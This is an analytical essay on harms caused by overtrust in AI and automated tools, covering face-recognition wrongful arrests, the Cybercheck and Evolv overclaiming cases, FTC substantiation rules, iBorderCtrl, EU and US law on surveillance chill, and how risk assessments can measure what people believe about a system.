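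The investigator and the detective left out caveats when they passed the identification on. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that it came from "facial recognition software", without saying who had run the search or how. The detective there compared the culprit's picture with an old photo of Williams and thought they looked alike. He told the court that Williams had been "identified" and didn't mention the software. The investigator told the other two counties, in writing, only that the culprit had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery case.

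Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, list evidence the detectives could have checked. Williams's social media posts were location-tagged in Oklahoma, where she had spent Christmas with her family. One of the fraudulent cheques was made out to a name that didn't match any of the account holders, and nobody looked into it.

Soldiers at an Oklahoma army base found the warrant during a routine identity check in June 2021, while Williams was helping her daughter deliver food. She spent 23 days in jail in Oklahoma and more than three months in jail in Montgomery County, whose prosecutors dropped their case in October. She then spent two months, until December, in another Maryland jail while fighting the charges from the other two counties. She lost her job because of the arrest.

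Police in the first county put too much trust in a face search. In the other two counties, the police trusted a bank investigator and a neighbouring police force. The investigator's message gave them no sign that software was involved, so they can hardly have overrated the software. One person's belief in a tool can therefore lead officials who have no opinion about the tool to harm someone.

### What fourteen cases can and can't show

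Williams is the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list of people wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false face match. The arrests took place between 2019 and 2025. Police often had evidence against the match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller than the suspect and 70 pounds heavier. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, the police didn't wait for the fingerprint and DNA results.

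In at least seven cases, police put the software's candidate in a photo line-up and a witness picked him out. This is not independent confirmation. The software found someone who resembles the culprit, and the other photos show people who resemble the culprit less, so the witness can mistake him for the culprit just as the detective can.

A *Washington Post* investigation published in January 2025 suggests that police commonly arrest people whom software has picked out, without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The newspaper examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had done this. The finding covers all such arrests, including those of people who may have been guilty.

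Neither source gives the rate of wrongful arrests, because nobody knows how many arrests began with a face search. Fourteen mistakes would be 1.4% of 1,000 such arrests, but only 0.014% of 100,000. A search that leads to the right person and a guilty plea rarely makes the news. But the list also misses every innocent person who never found out that software was involved. Williams could have been one of them, because the detective left it out of his application.

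The known cases probably also overrepresent people with unusually good alibis. Yu and Wessler name four people, including Lipps and Williams, whom police arrested for crimes far from their homes. A cigarette purchase several states away is easy to find and hard to dispute. An innocent person who lives a mile from the bank and was home alone that afternoon has no such evidence, and if she pleads guilty to get out of jail, her case will count as a correct match.

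Police may face few consequences for their mistakes. Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Florida, was one of the four. His lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), alleges that the officer who swore the affidavit for his arrest was promoted to corporal in December 2024, four months after the arrest.

### Cybercheck

Face search software does find similar faces, and the mistake is in how people interpret the results. Police and prosecutors trusted Cybercheck without even knowing whether it could do what its maker advertised.

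Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) is the fullest investigation of Cybercheck, which a Canadian company, Global Intelligence, sold to American police for as little as $309 a case. An investigator typed in the details of a crime, and the system produced a report that placed a suspect at a location, sometimes years in the past. It supposedly gathered the suspect's email addresses, phone numbers and online names from public information into a "cyber profile", then worked out which wireless devices the profile had connected to.

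The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process was fully automated and used more than 700 algorithms. At a murder trial in November 2022, he said that 345 law enforcement agencies had run about 24,000 searches since 2017. He also said that only one of the roughly 2,900 location searches since January 2021 had put a person in the wrong place, which would make Cybercheck 99.97% accurate.

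Nobody could check this figure, because Cybercheck kept no record of its sources or of how it calculated the accuracy rating in each report. Mosher said storing the data would be impossible and any skilled investigator could find the same information. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, disagreed after reviewing the reports with colleagues. To learn whether a phone connected to a particular wireless network, an analyst must intercept the signal or obtain the device or the network's logs, and none of those is public.

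Phillip Mendoza was a suspect in a fatal shooting in Akron, Ohio, on 2 August 2020. According to his lawyer, Donald Malarcik, a police employee mistakenly entered the date as 20 August. Cybercheck placed Mendoza at the scene on 20 August, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. A later report with the correct date was otherwise identical, including the time of day and the devices involved. Either Mendoza had been at the same spot at the same time on both days, or the result didn't depend on the date. The company behind Cybercheck stood by both reports.

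Malarcik asked for a hearing on whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury. Prosecutors withdrew the report two days before the hearing. Other challenges ended similarly.

| Defendant | Cybercheck's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phillip Mendoza, Ohio | Placed him at a shooting, first on the wrong date | Prosecutors withdrew it; he pleaded guilty and must serve at least 15 years |
| Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, Ohio | Jurors heard it and the defence didn't challenge it | Convicted of murder; an appeals court upheld both verdicts |
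| Javion Rankin and three others, Ohio | Judges excluded it unless the company shared its source code | Prosecutors appealed several rulings, and an appeals court found in 2024 that the exclusion was an error, for reasons unrelated to whether the tool works |
| Sergio Cerna, Texas | Linked him to a printer near the victim's body, with 97.25% accuracy | The prosecutor withdrew it halfway through a hearing; a jury convicted him anyway |
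| A defendant in Boulder, Colorado | Prosecutors planned to call Mosher as an expert | They dropped the charges after learning that he had not testified in two Canadian cases, as he had told the court |
| Edward Holley, New York | State police cited it when they arrested him for a 2003 murder | Excluded as unreliable; a jury acquitted him in March 2026 |

Global Intelligence told Wired that Mosher had felt he needed to mention all his involvement with courts, and that other prosecutors had seen the Canadian matter as a misunderstanding. In October 2024, the sheriff's office in Akron's county confirmed that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath.

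Police customers had doubts too. An email provider told Ohio's Bureau of Criminal Investigation that an address in a Cybercheck report had never existed. A resident of Aurora, Colorado, had never owned the router that supposedly linked a suspect to the home. An analyst in Mississippi called the company's information about a missing child "completely false". But Aurora's police department found the tool "beneficial" in two of its five cases. In Illinois, Cybercheck correctly placed a missing girl and her mother in Oregon, but the sergeant couldn't get a search warrant because the report contained no evidence. These cases are too few to calculate an accuracy rate, but they are hard to reconcile with one error in 2,900.

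### How belief in Cybercheck spread

Wired found little sign that agencies had asked for evidence that the tool worked, and they relied on each other instead. When prosecutors in Akron's county were deciding whether to use the reports, they consulted the state bureau's cybercrime unit. According to Brad Gessner, the prosecutors' chief counsel, the unit replied that the technology made sense and that they would love to have it. The bureau's investigators also introduced the company's salespeople to other agencies. The bureau later decided not to renew its $30,000 trial contract because the tool had produced so few leads.

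The Texas prosecutor, Lisa Borden, said that she was curious about a new technology and wanted to see how far it would get. Leaving that question to a court is reasonable if somebody challenges the evidence. Nobody challenged Mosher's evidence in the trials of Mahdi and Black, so both juries heard it without the scrutiny that later led prosecutors to drop it in other cases. The verdicts may still be right. Gessner says that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had independently found some of the same things.

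His office has since asked other companies whether they can provide the same kind of location search, which Lee's team thinks would require a warrant. The prosecutors lost confidence in one product but still believe that another company can sell them the capability.

*News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* (Gomez, 2024) reports that, in the Holley case, messages between a state police investigator and Mosher show they knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. The police cited it despite those concerns. Holley was in jail from his indictment in January 2024 until his acquittal, according to *Edward Holley speaks out after acquittal in Megan McDonald murder retrial* (Gomez, 2026). Cybercheck can't be blamed for all of that time. Holley had been a suspect for years, partly because of conflicting statements, and the special prosecutor said in 2024 that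 she had not relied on the tool.

His jury did hear results from another piece of software, which analysed DNA from the victim's phone and found that it was 53 times more likely to match Holley than a random person. The company's witness told the jury that this was a low figure. *Not guilty verdict* (Nandy, 2026) reports that the foreperson, who had initially leaned towards convicting, called the DNA evidence "weak". Jurors can give a weak software result limited weight when someone explains its weakness to them.

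### Belief or bad police work

The wrongful arrests are type (B) harm because they required both an error and excessive trust in the tool. Lipps would not have been arrested if the search had returned only the culprit, or if the detective had treated her photo as one of several look-alikes and asked where she was in April.

Better software reduces wrongful arrests only if officers' growing trust in it doesn't cancel out the gain in accuracy. Suppose police make 10,000 searches, 20% of them produce a false lead, and officers arrest someone without checking in 5% of those cases. That makes 100 wrongful arrests. If the software improves until only 10% of searches produce a false lead, but officers trust it more and skip the check in 15% of those cases, the number rises to 150.

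Many people in policing would blame careless detectives for these arrests and call the software a distraction, and there is a lot to support this view. Mistaken eyewitnesses led to wrongful arrests long before face search existed. Belief in AI doesn't explain why a detective took five weeks to learn that his suspect was in the local jail. FindLaw points out that several authorities besides Fargo's police contributed to Lipps's detention. Clearview's warning was in place, and a detective who followed it would probably have cleared her.

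In an interview with A&E, the ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler compared a face match to an anonymous tip. He said that police would do all kinds of things to corroborate a tip, and that in Lipps's case they had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. If he is right that detectives check tips more carefully than matches of similar reliability, general carelessness can't fully explain why they fail to check matches. A lawyer quoted by the Mozilla Foundation similarly thinks that police become less critical of other evidence once software has returned a result. Both are advocates giving their impressions, and neither offers data on how often this happens.

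To test whether a lead's source affects how carefully detectives check it, researchers could give them case files that differ only in whether the lead came from software, an anonymous caller or a colleague, and count how many ask for an alibi check. Laboratory studies of automation bias have produced conflicting results.

It is also unclear what the detectives in these cases believed. They may have trusted their own eyes more than the software, since both the Fargo and Montgomery detectives compared photos before they acted. Even so, a detective who treats his own comparison as independent confirmation misunderstands the software, which is designed to find someone who would pass that comparison.

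So belief probably explains why a resemblance was treated as an identification, and poor procedure explains why nobody caught the error for months. Fixing procedure has the advantage of working whatever officers believe. Detroit's police department wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020, and under its settlement with him, officers can no longer request a warrant based only on a face search and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar law. A rule like that might have spared Kimberlee Williams in Montgomery County. It would have been harder to apply in the other two counties, where the police did not know that anyone had run a face search.

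## Regulators' records of exaggerated claims

Police bought Cybercheck based on an accuracy figure that nobody could check. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Since a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer, it has treated an advertising claim made without a "reasonable basis" as a violation. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that this applies even if the claim turns out to be true.

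Under the FTC's policy statement on evidence for advertising claims, a company must have any kind of proof that its advert implies it has. If the advert doesn't imply a particular kind, the FTC assumes that customers expect the claim to have a reasonable basis, and it decides what counts as one partly by weighing the costs and benefits of getting the evidence.

A vendor that prints "detects 95% of weapons" on a scanner it has never tested breaks the law even if the figure happens to be right. The FTC can therefore act without first finding out how well the scanner works. It also doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive or that anybody was deceived, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out, so it need not trace an injury to each buyer. Withdrawing the advert is no defence either, according to a legal outline published by NYIPLA, an association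 of intellectual property lawyers.

The rule therefore addresses type (B) harm, where people believe a system is more accurate than it is. A vendor who describes an emotion detector honestly complies with the rule, even if employees respond to the detector by hiding their moods.

### Evolv and the seven-inch knife

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, and software to decide which are weapons. In 2021 Evolv's then chief executive, Peter George, said it had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to the BBC. Evolv promised in its marketing that people could walk through without emptying their pockets and that customers would need 70% less labour than with metal detectors. More than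 800 schools in 40 states installed the scanners.

In November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint alleging that these claims were false or unsupported. It objected to Evolv's claim that Express was a weapons detector, not a metal detector. In a passage quoted by EFF, the FTC called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal, and harmless metal objects can set them off.

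The complaint's second count concerned a 2021 test of the scanner by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a university research centre, at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv described the centre as "fully independent" and released a favourable 25-page report, which a careful buyer looking for outside evidence would have found. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 52-page version that Evolv did not release. That version became public only because someone mistakenly sent it to IPVM, a firm that analyses security products. It showed that the scanner had detected 58% of knives and had missed two very small handguns on two passes. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove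 negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences, all without telling customers.

In October 2022 someone reportedly carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, and a student was stabbed with it. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The superintendent at the time told the BBC that the scanner "truly, truly does not find knives".

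The 50% could mean that half of the alarms were false, or that half of the people without weapons set off an alarm. The second is much more likely, because so few students carry weapons. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, gives records from Dorchester County, Maryland. Its publisher has an affiliated investment fund that had bet on Evolv's shares. In seven months the county's scanners made 145,460 scans and raised 33,515 alerts (23% of scans), of which 123 (one in 272) turned out to be weapons. A scanner with only half of its alarms false would be far better than anything Evolv's customers have reported.

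The scanners' results also vary with who walks through them. In a 2024 trial on the New York subway, 2,749 scans found 12 knives and no guns, and produced 118 false positives (4%). Subway passengers were probably less likely than students to be carrying laptops and ring binders, which often set off the scanners in schools.

These proportions can also lead guards to disbelieve the scanner's alerts, because somebody who has searched 271 bags and found laptops will expect a laptop in the next one. In Pittsburgh in November 2024, a scanner flagged a student's gun and the school failed to confiscate it. Cera and Koppelman don't explain why, so disbelief is only one possible reason. If staff did ignore a correct alert, that would be type (C) harm from an oversold product.

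### What the order did

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge approved the order on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about detecting weapons, false alarms, speed or labour costs if they are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. The evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. EFF wrongly reported that Evolv could no longer make these claims.

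The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. This applied to schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, unless they had run a pilot of at least 30 days before signing, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. Most of these exclusions apply to schools that had seen the scanners in use before signing or buying more, and so could judge them on more than the marketing.

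Evolv paid no fine or refunds because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't obtain money under the power it used here. Holyoak supported the complaint but argued that giving schools the right to cancel was effectively a refund, because it released them from future payments (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Ferguson thought it was lawful because it returned nothing that the schools had already paid. Evolv did agree in April 2026 to pay its investors $15 million to settle claims that it had misled the market about its product, its testing and its accounts (*Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

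Mike Ellenbogen, then Evolv's interim chief executive, said that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and that the inquiry was about past marketing language. That fits the order, which lets Evolv keep selling the same scanner, but it fits the complaint less well. By Ferguson's account, the FTC alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false positives were as high as 50% at settings that detected more of them. The FTC had to decide only whether Evolv could support its claims, not whether the scanner was effective, so the settlement is not an endorsement.

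### From the sales pitch to the school gate

Emails from Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, show how a buyer can come to believe a vendor's claims. Louisville Public Media's *How a tech company steered JCPS into a multimillion-dollar weapons detection deal* (2023) reports that Katy DeFerrari, a district official, asked Evolv's saleswoman for material for a proposal to the school board. She asked how the scanner differed from a metal detector, why the AI was designed as it was, and what its limitations were. Evolv, which stood to gain from the sale, was therefore the district's source on the product's weaknesses.

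DeFerrari, a staff member, presented the proposal to the board in April 2023. It described Evolv's technology, but she rarely named the company. She told the board that Chromebooks, water bottles and umbrellas set off the alarm, and one member objected that there was "little to no research" on whether the scanner worked. Evolv's saleswoman wrote afterwards that she hoped to "squash" the impression that nobody knew whether it worked. She sent company blog posts and pointed to a federal anti-terrorism designation, which the Department of Homeland Security grants after reviewing what a company submits, without testing the product itself.

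The district then invited bids. Its specification turned a sales claim into an official requirement by calling for AI that could tell threats from phones and keys. It also called for a speed of about 3,600 people an hour and tablets that show where on the body a weapon is, and it described the position of the indicator lights. An Evolv reseller won a two-year contract worth $11.7 million, and a competitor with a similar, cheaper product scored lowest for meeting the specification. The district says the process was fair and that it could have bought Evolv's scanners through an existing contract but chose to invite bids.

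A guard operating the system sees a tablet image with a box around part of a student's body, but not the withheld report or the emails. His beliefs about the system depend on who trains him and how often he finds a laptop instead of a weapon. Some buyers test the system themselves. Lawrence Fernandez, who runs security for a school district in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that he had law enforcement officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable", and that small knives could get through on lighter settings.

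A claim can lose its qualifications at each of these steps, as happened with the face match that led to Kimberlee Williams's arrest. The consequences can be worse when the buyer is a government. In 2014 the BBC found evidence of organised cheating in English tests that foreign students took for UK visas. Raji and colleagues describe how the testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for people who had sat tests for others. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests, about 34,000, as invalid. The Home Office had no expertise to check the results and did not, at that stage, get an expert opinion on their quality, but it trusted them and began to cancel visas. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If that is the share of invalid results that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 people were falsely accused. Around 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, though only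 some of them by disproving the accusation.

### Why schools kept the scanners

Of the 65 school customers who could cancel, 60 stayed and four of those ordered more scanners, according to Evolv (2025). These customers had about 4% of the company's installed scanners. Cancelling mid-year would have meant finding a replacement, so staying doesn't prove the schools were satisfied. But all five that left asked to keep their scanners until the summer, which suggests even they thought having the scanners was better than having none.

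Many officials value the scanners as a deterrent. Bryan DalPorto, head of security for schools in Niagara Falls, New York, called them "a huge deterrent". A Utah district said in KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* that it had fewer weapons on campus after installing them. Prince William County, Virginia, found 72% fewer non-gun weapons in its first year with the scanners.

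The fall suggests that the scanners deterred students from bringing knives, because the district had just started to scan everybody and staff should have found more knives if students were still carrying as many. But districts tend to buy scanners after a bad year, and the next year is often better anyway. Students may also have found other ways to bring weapons in. An official in the county said the scanners discouraged vaping too, although Evolv didn't design them for that. If he is right, some students are discouraged from vaping because they overestimate what the scanners can find.

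The bluff works only for a limited time, for the same reasons as the expenses software's. One parent at a Utah school told KSL that "anything can get in" if students hold their backpacks lower, and her children's classmates have presumably heard the same. Buyers and students also learned from publicity about the FTC's case that knives get through. A school that relies on the scanner's reputation therefore has a reason to dislike accurate information about it. Some administrators don't seem to mind such information. Atlanta's head of school security, Ronald Applin, told Education Week (2023) that "technology has limitations" which schools have to understand and work around.

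### Workado, IntelliVision and HireVue

Workado sold a program, trained on academic writing, that it said was 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement, alleging that independent testing had found the program 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. The buyer of such a tool loses a subscription fee, and a writer can lose a job if a client believes the tool when it wrongly labels their work as AI-written.

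IntelliVision sold face recognition software that it described as free of gender and racial bias and trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence that the software was free of bias, and that the training images came from about 100,000 people, with software generating variants of the same faces. The company had to stop making unsupported claims but did not pay a fine.

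HireVue's software scored recorded job interviews partly on applicants' facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to investigate, arguing that the practice was unfair and deceptive. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces, saying its analysis of applicants' words had improved so much that the visual data added little. The company did not concede that the facial scores had been invalid, and the FTC neither issued an order in the case nor publicly ruled on the scores. Applicants who read about the complaint but missed the announcement may still be controlling their expressions in the belief that the software analyses them.

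The FTC has since changed direction on AI, but apparently not on this rule. The Workado case came under Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025. In late 2025, in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells a writing tool. The original complaint was that subscribers could use the tool to produce fake reviews, so the case was about the misuse of a product that worked. Ferguson had opposed that case from the start, but he supported the Evolv complaint in full.

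### A lie detector for Europe's borders

Governments also fund systems whose abilities they later can't or won't document. Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up border checks. Travellers answered an animated policeman's questions through their webcams at home while software called Silent Talker looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly reveal lies, and a border guard then saw the resulting score.

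The developers reported an accuracy of about 75%. *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) reports that this figure came from an experiment with 30 people, most of them European men, although the system was meant for travellers from outside the EU. If each person counts once, a sample that small is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 87%. Minkin and Brandner compare the result with a study in which trained parole officers spotted lies 77% of the time, but the lies in the two studies differed, so the results are only loosely comparable.

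Even if the software really were 75% accurate, it would be of little use at a border, where few travellers lie. If one in 1,000 did, software that judged 75% of both liars and honest people correctly would flag 333 honest travellers for every liar it caught. A reporter who tried the system for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* answered all 16 questions truthfully, and the software classed four of her answers as lies, which is the average result for software that is right about three honest answers in four. The guard told her that the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out.

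The public knows about the claim and the tiny experiment behind it, but the results of tests at the Hungarian, Latvian and Greek borders, which could have shown how well the system worked, have not been published. Researchers at the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, requested the project's documents and received hundreds of heavily redacted pages. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for access. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the funding agency had withheld too much but could protect the developers' commercial interests. Breyer lost his appeal in 2023.

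### The assumption that AI works

Raji and colleagues argue that lawmakers and critics, like buyers, make the mistake of assuming that a product does what its vendor says. They call this the functionality assumption, and argue that ethics guidelines, fairness audits and rules on explaining decisions are usually based on it. An audit of a hiring tool, for example, typically checks whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it predicts job performance. Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 reported incidents from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the failures into four kinds.

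| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No available data could support the prediction | Inferring from a face that somebody is a criminal |
| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly | Idaho set disability assistance with a formula built after discarding two-thirds of its records |
| Failure after deployment | Real conditions differ from those in testing | Las Vegas police ran face searches with unsuitable pictures almost half the time |
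| Communication failure | The vendor overstates or misdescribes the product | ScaleFactor sold "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did |

These kinds of failure often occur together. Evolv's case is mainly a communication failure, but its scanner also performed worse among schoolbags than its marketing suggested. Critics of iBorderCtrl think it attempted an impossible task, because psychologists disagree about whether facial movements reveal deceit. Minkin and Brandner reply that a disputed theory wouldn't matter if the software were accurate enough, which makes the unpublished results more important than the theory.

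Raji and colleagues say that there is no need to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a product that doesn't work, because it shouldn't be on the market. Schools that value a scanner as a deterrent even though it misses things would disagree. The argument is also weaker for general-purpose AI, which has improved greatly since 2022. It still applies to narrow products like scanners and lie detectors, whose buyers can't easily tell how well they work. Treating AI products that don't work as ordinary defective products is practical because consumer protection, warranty and product liability law already exist.

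This evidence doesn't show how common overclaiming is. The FTC chooses its cases, and it acted against Evolv after the BBC and IPVM had spent years investigating the company. A vendor that no one has investigated in this way may never appear in the records. The 283 incidents came from a database of controversies, and Raji and colleagues kept only those that involved a failure, so the incidents don't show what share of AI products fail. The allegations against Evolv, Workado and IntelliVision ended in settlements, so no court decided whether they were true.

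The harm is just as hard to add up, partly because the FTC doesn't have to prove it. Blaming Evolv's marketing for the Utica stabbing requires knowing what the school would have done without that marketing. An ordinary metal detector would probably have reacted to a seven-inch knife, but the school might have bought nothing. The financial harm is easier to estimate. In Louisville, the losing bidder put the five-year cost of its own scanners at about $3 million and of Evolv's at $17 million. Those are a competitor's figures, and part of the difference paid for a feature its scanners lacked, a box on the tablet that shows where to search.

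## How tests and risk assessments can count belief

The FTC checks what a vendor claimed and what evidence it had for the claim. It doesn't have to find out what buyers, guards or students came to believe, and the rules written for AI rarely require anyone else to.

### What the rules ask about

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes close in its definition of "intended purpose", which largely determines the duties that apply to a system. The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A company that advertises an ordinary video tool to the police as a lie detector therefore takes on the duties that come with lie detectors, even if the tool can't detect lies. But the definition covers only what the provider says, so it leaves out what customers conclude from films, news or each other.

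Since February 2025 the Act has banned software that infers emotions from faces, voices or other bodily data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies however accurate the software is, so it also prevents type (A) harm. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclude software that infers mood from written text from the ban, so it doesn't stop an employer from scoring the tone of its workers' emails.

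The Act lists lie detectors for police and border authorities as "high-risk", along with hiring tools and software that monitors students for cheating. Providers of these systems must test their accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also design each system so that the person overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Most of these duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

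The Act thus partly addresses what operators believe. It also requires an announcement to subjects, but it doesn't require anyone to assess how the announcement affects the people who hear it.

EU data protection law requires an organisation to assess the impact of risky data processing before starting it. The assessment must cover the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which can include freedom of speech and movement, according to 2017 guidance from European regulators. An assessor could therefore count a chilling effect. The organisation must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", but a worker can object to a camera without saying what she thinks it can detect.

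The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It recommends that organisations document a system's limits, its effects on individuals and communities, and the types of users "along with their expectations". That last item is the closest any of these documents comes to covering perceived capability. But the users of an emotion detector are the managers who read its output, and the man who takes his calls in the stairwell is one of the people it affects. The framework encourages feedback from affected communities, so an organisation could ask him what he thinks the detector can do, but it could also work through every item without asking him.

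None of these rules covers the empty box in the hypothetical office. The box infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system under the Act. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on video devices that EU data protection law doesn't apply to fake cameras because they process no personal data. It adds that a country's own laws may still apply.

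### Fear as a legal injury

American courts have had to decide whether fear of surveillance counts as an injury. A person can sue in federal court only if she has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, a lawsuit over the US Army's collection of information about civilians' political activities. The plaintiffs said that the mere existence of the programme chilled free speech. The Court ruled that a "subjective chill" was not enough without "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". The plaintiffs' case was also weakened when their lawyer conceded that they had not been frightened into silence themselves, and said they were speaking for millions of less courageous people. Lawsuits about chilling effects tend to have this problem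 because the people most silenced by surveillance are also the least likely to sue the government.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made standing harder to get. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They expected it to pick up their conversations with clients and sources, and some had begun to fly abroad to talk in person. The Court, again by five votes to four, held that their fear depended on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target and how. It added that they couldn't create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm that was not "certainly impending". The Snowden leaks, a few months later, included a court order for the call records of a telephone company's customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the ACLU sue over the collection of call records because,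 as a customer, it could now show that the government had its records. People who had feared surveillance without such proof had borne much the same burdens.

The dispute over visa holders' social media depends on the same point. The government, represented by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, argues that a chill counts as an injury only for people who are actually under surveillance. It says the unions can't show this because, by their own account, the State Department extended its checks to more categories of visa in December 2025, so the checks can't have covered everybody before then. It also relies on a Supreme Court decision of April 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, in which the plaintiff's fear was reasonable partly because it was the target of a government investigation.

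In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, the unions' lawyers, Hasan, Poirot and colleagues (2026), answer that the test is whether the government's conduct would "deter a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. They say the plaintiffs in *Laird* could point only to possible future misuse, whereas officials have now announced that they are watching everyone, threatened people who express certain views, and arrested some of them. The brief also mentions automated tools that "appear to make such universal, all-seeing review possible". The tools only need to appear capable of this for the argument to work, because it concerns what a reasonable person would fear.

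On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions have standing to sue on behalf of their members and over the harm to their own work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Hasan and colleagues point out that at this stage of a case, the court accepts plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without requiring proof. The judge has therefore not found that the government watches every visa holder, or that AI does the watching. The docket showed no further ruling by mid-November.

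Courts have reached different results on related claims. The plaintiffs in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), who challenge the government's powers to revoke visas and deport people for their speech, also defeated a motion to dismiss for lack of standing. But in June 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a suit by two documentary film organisations against the rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media history. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that the court found the organisations hadn't shown that winning would remedy their injuries.

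On the government's reading, two visa holders could delete the same posts for the same reason, but only the one whose account officials had checked would have an injury. Courts may have good reasons for such a rule, since otherwise anybody could sue over any programme by claiming to fear it. A risk assessment doesn't decide who may sue, so it can count both people. The unions' test is also partly a question of fact, because an experiment could measure how many ordinary people stop speaking after a particular announcement.

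### Recording beliefs next to test results

An assessor can measure what people believe about cheating-detection software by asking them, "If 100 students cheated, how many would it flag?" Their answers are numbers that she can compare with the software's test results, unlike answers to "Do you trust the software?"

A hypothetical university uses software to monitor exams. Tests under real exam conditions show that the software flags 10% of cheats and 2% of honest students. If 120 of 1,000 students cheat, it flags 12 cheats and about 18 honest students, so about 40% of its flags are correct. The assessor then asks students, invigilators and the official who bought the software for their estimates of these figures.

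| Question | Test result | Students | Invigilators | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 cheats, how many does it flag? | 10 | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Of 100 honest students, how many does it flag? | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Of 100 flags, how many are correct? | 40 | 50 | 90 | 95 |

The students think the software catches six times as many cheats as it does and wrongly flags four times as many honest students as it does. A single question about accuracy could have hidden both mistakes, because one makes the software seem better than it is and the other makes it seem worse. The first mistake discourages cheating, and the second discourages honest students from doing anything that might look odd. The invigilators mistakenly think that 90% of flags are correct, so they have little reason to check them, which exposes honest students to false accusations.

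Assessors should report the spread of people's estimates as well as the average, because two groups with the same average can behave differently. Suppose a student cheats unless she thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. If every student puts the chance at 30%, nobody cheats. If half of them put it at 60% and half at zero, the average is still 30%, but half of them are willing to cheat.

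She should also ask what people think happens after a flag, since a student who expects expulsion will be more cautious than one who expects an email. And she should ask where each belief came from. The buyer, for example, can show her the sales presentation so she can check which of his figures appear in it. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, the vendor should have evidence for those figures.

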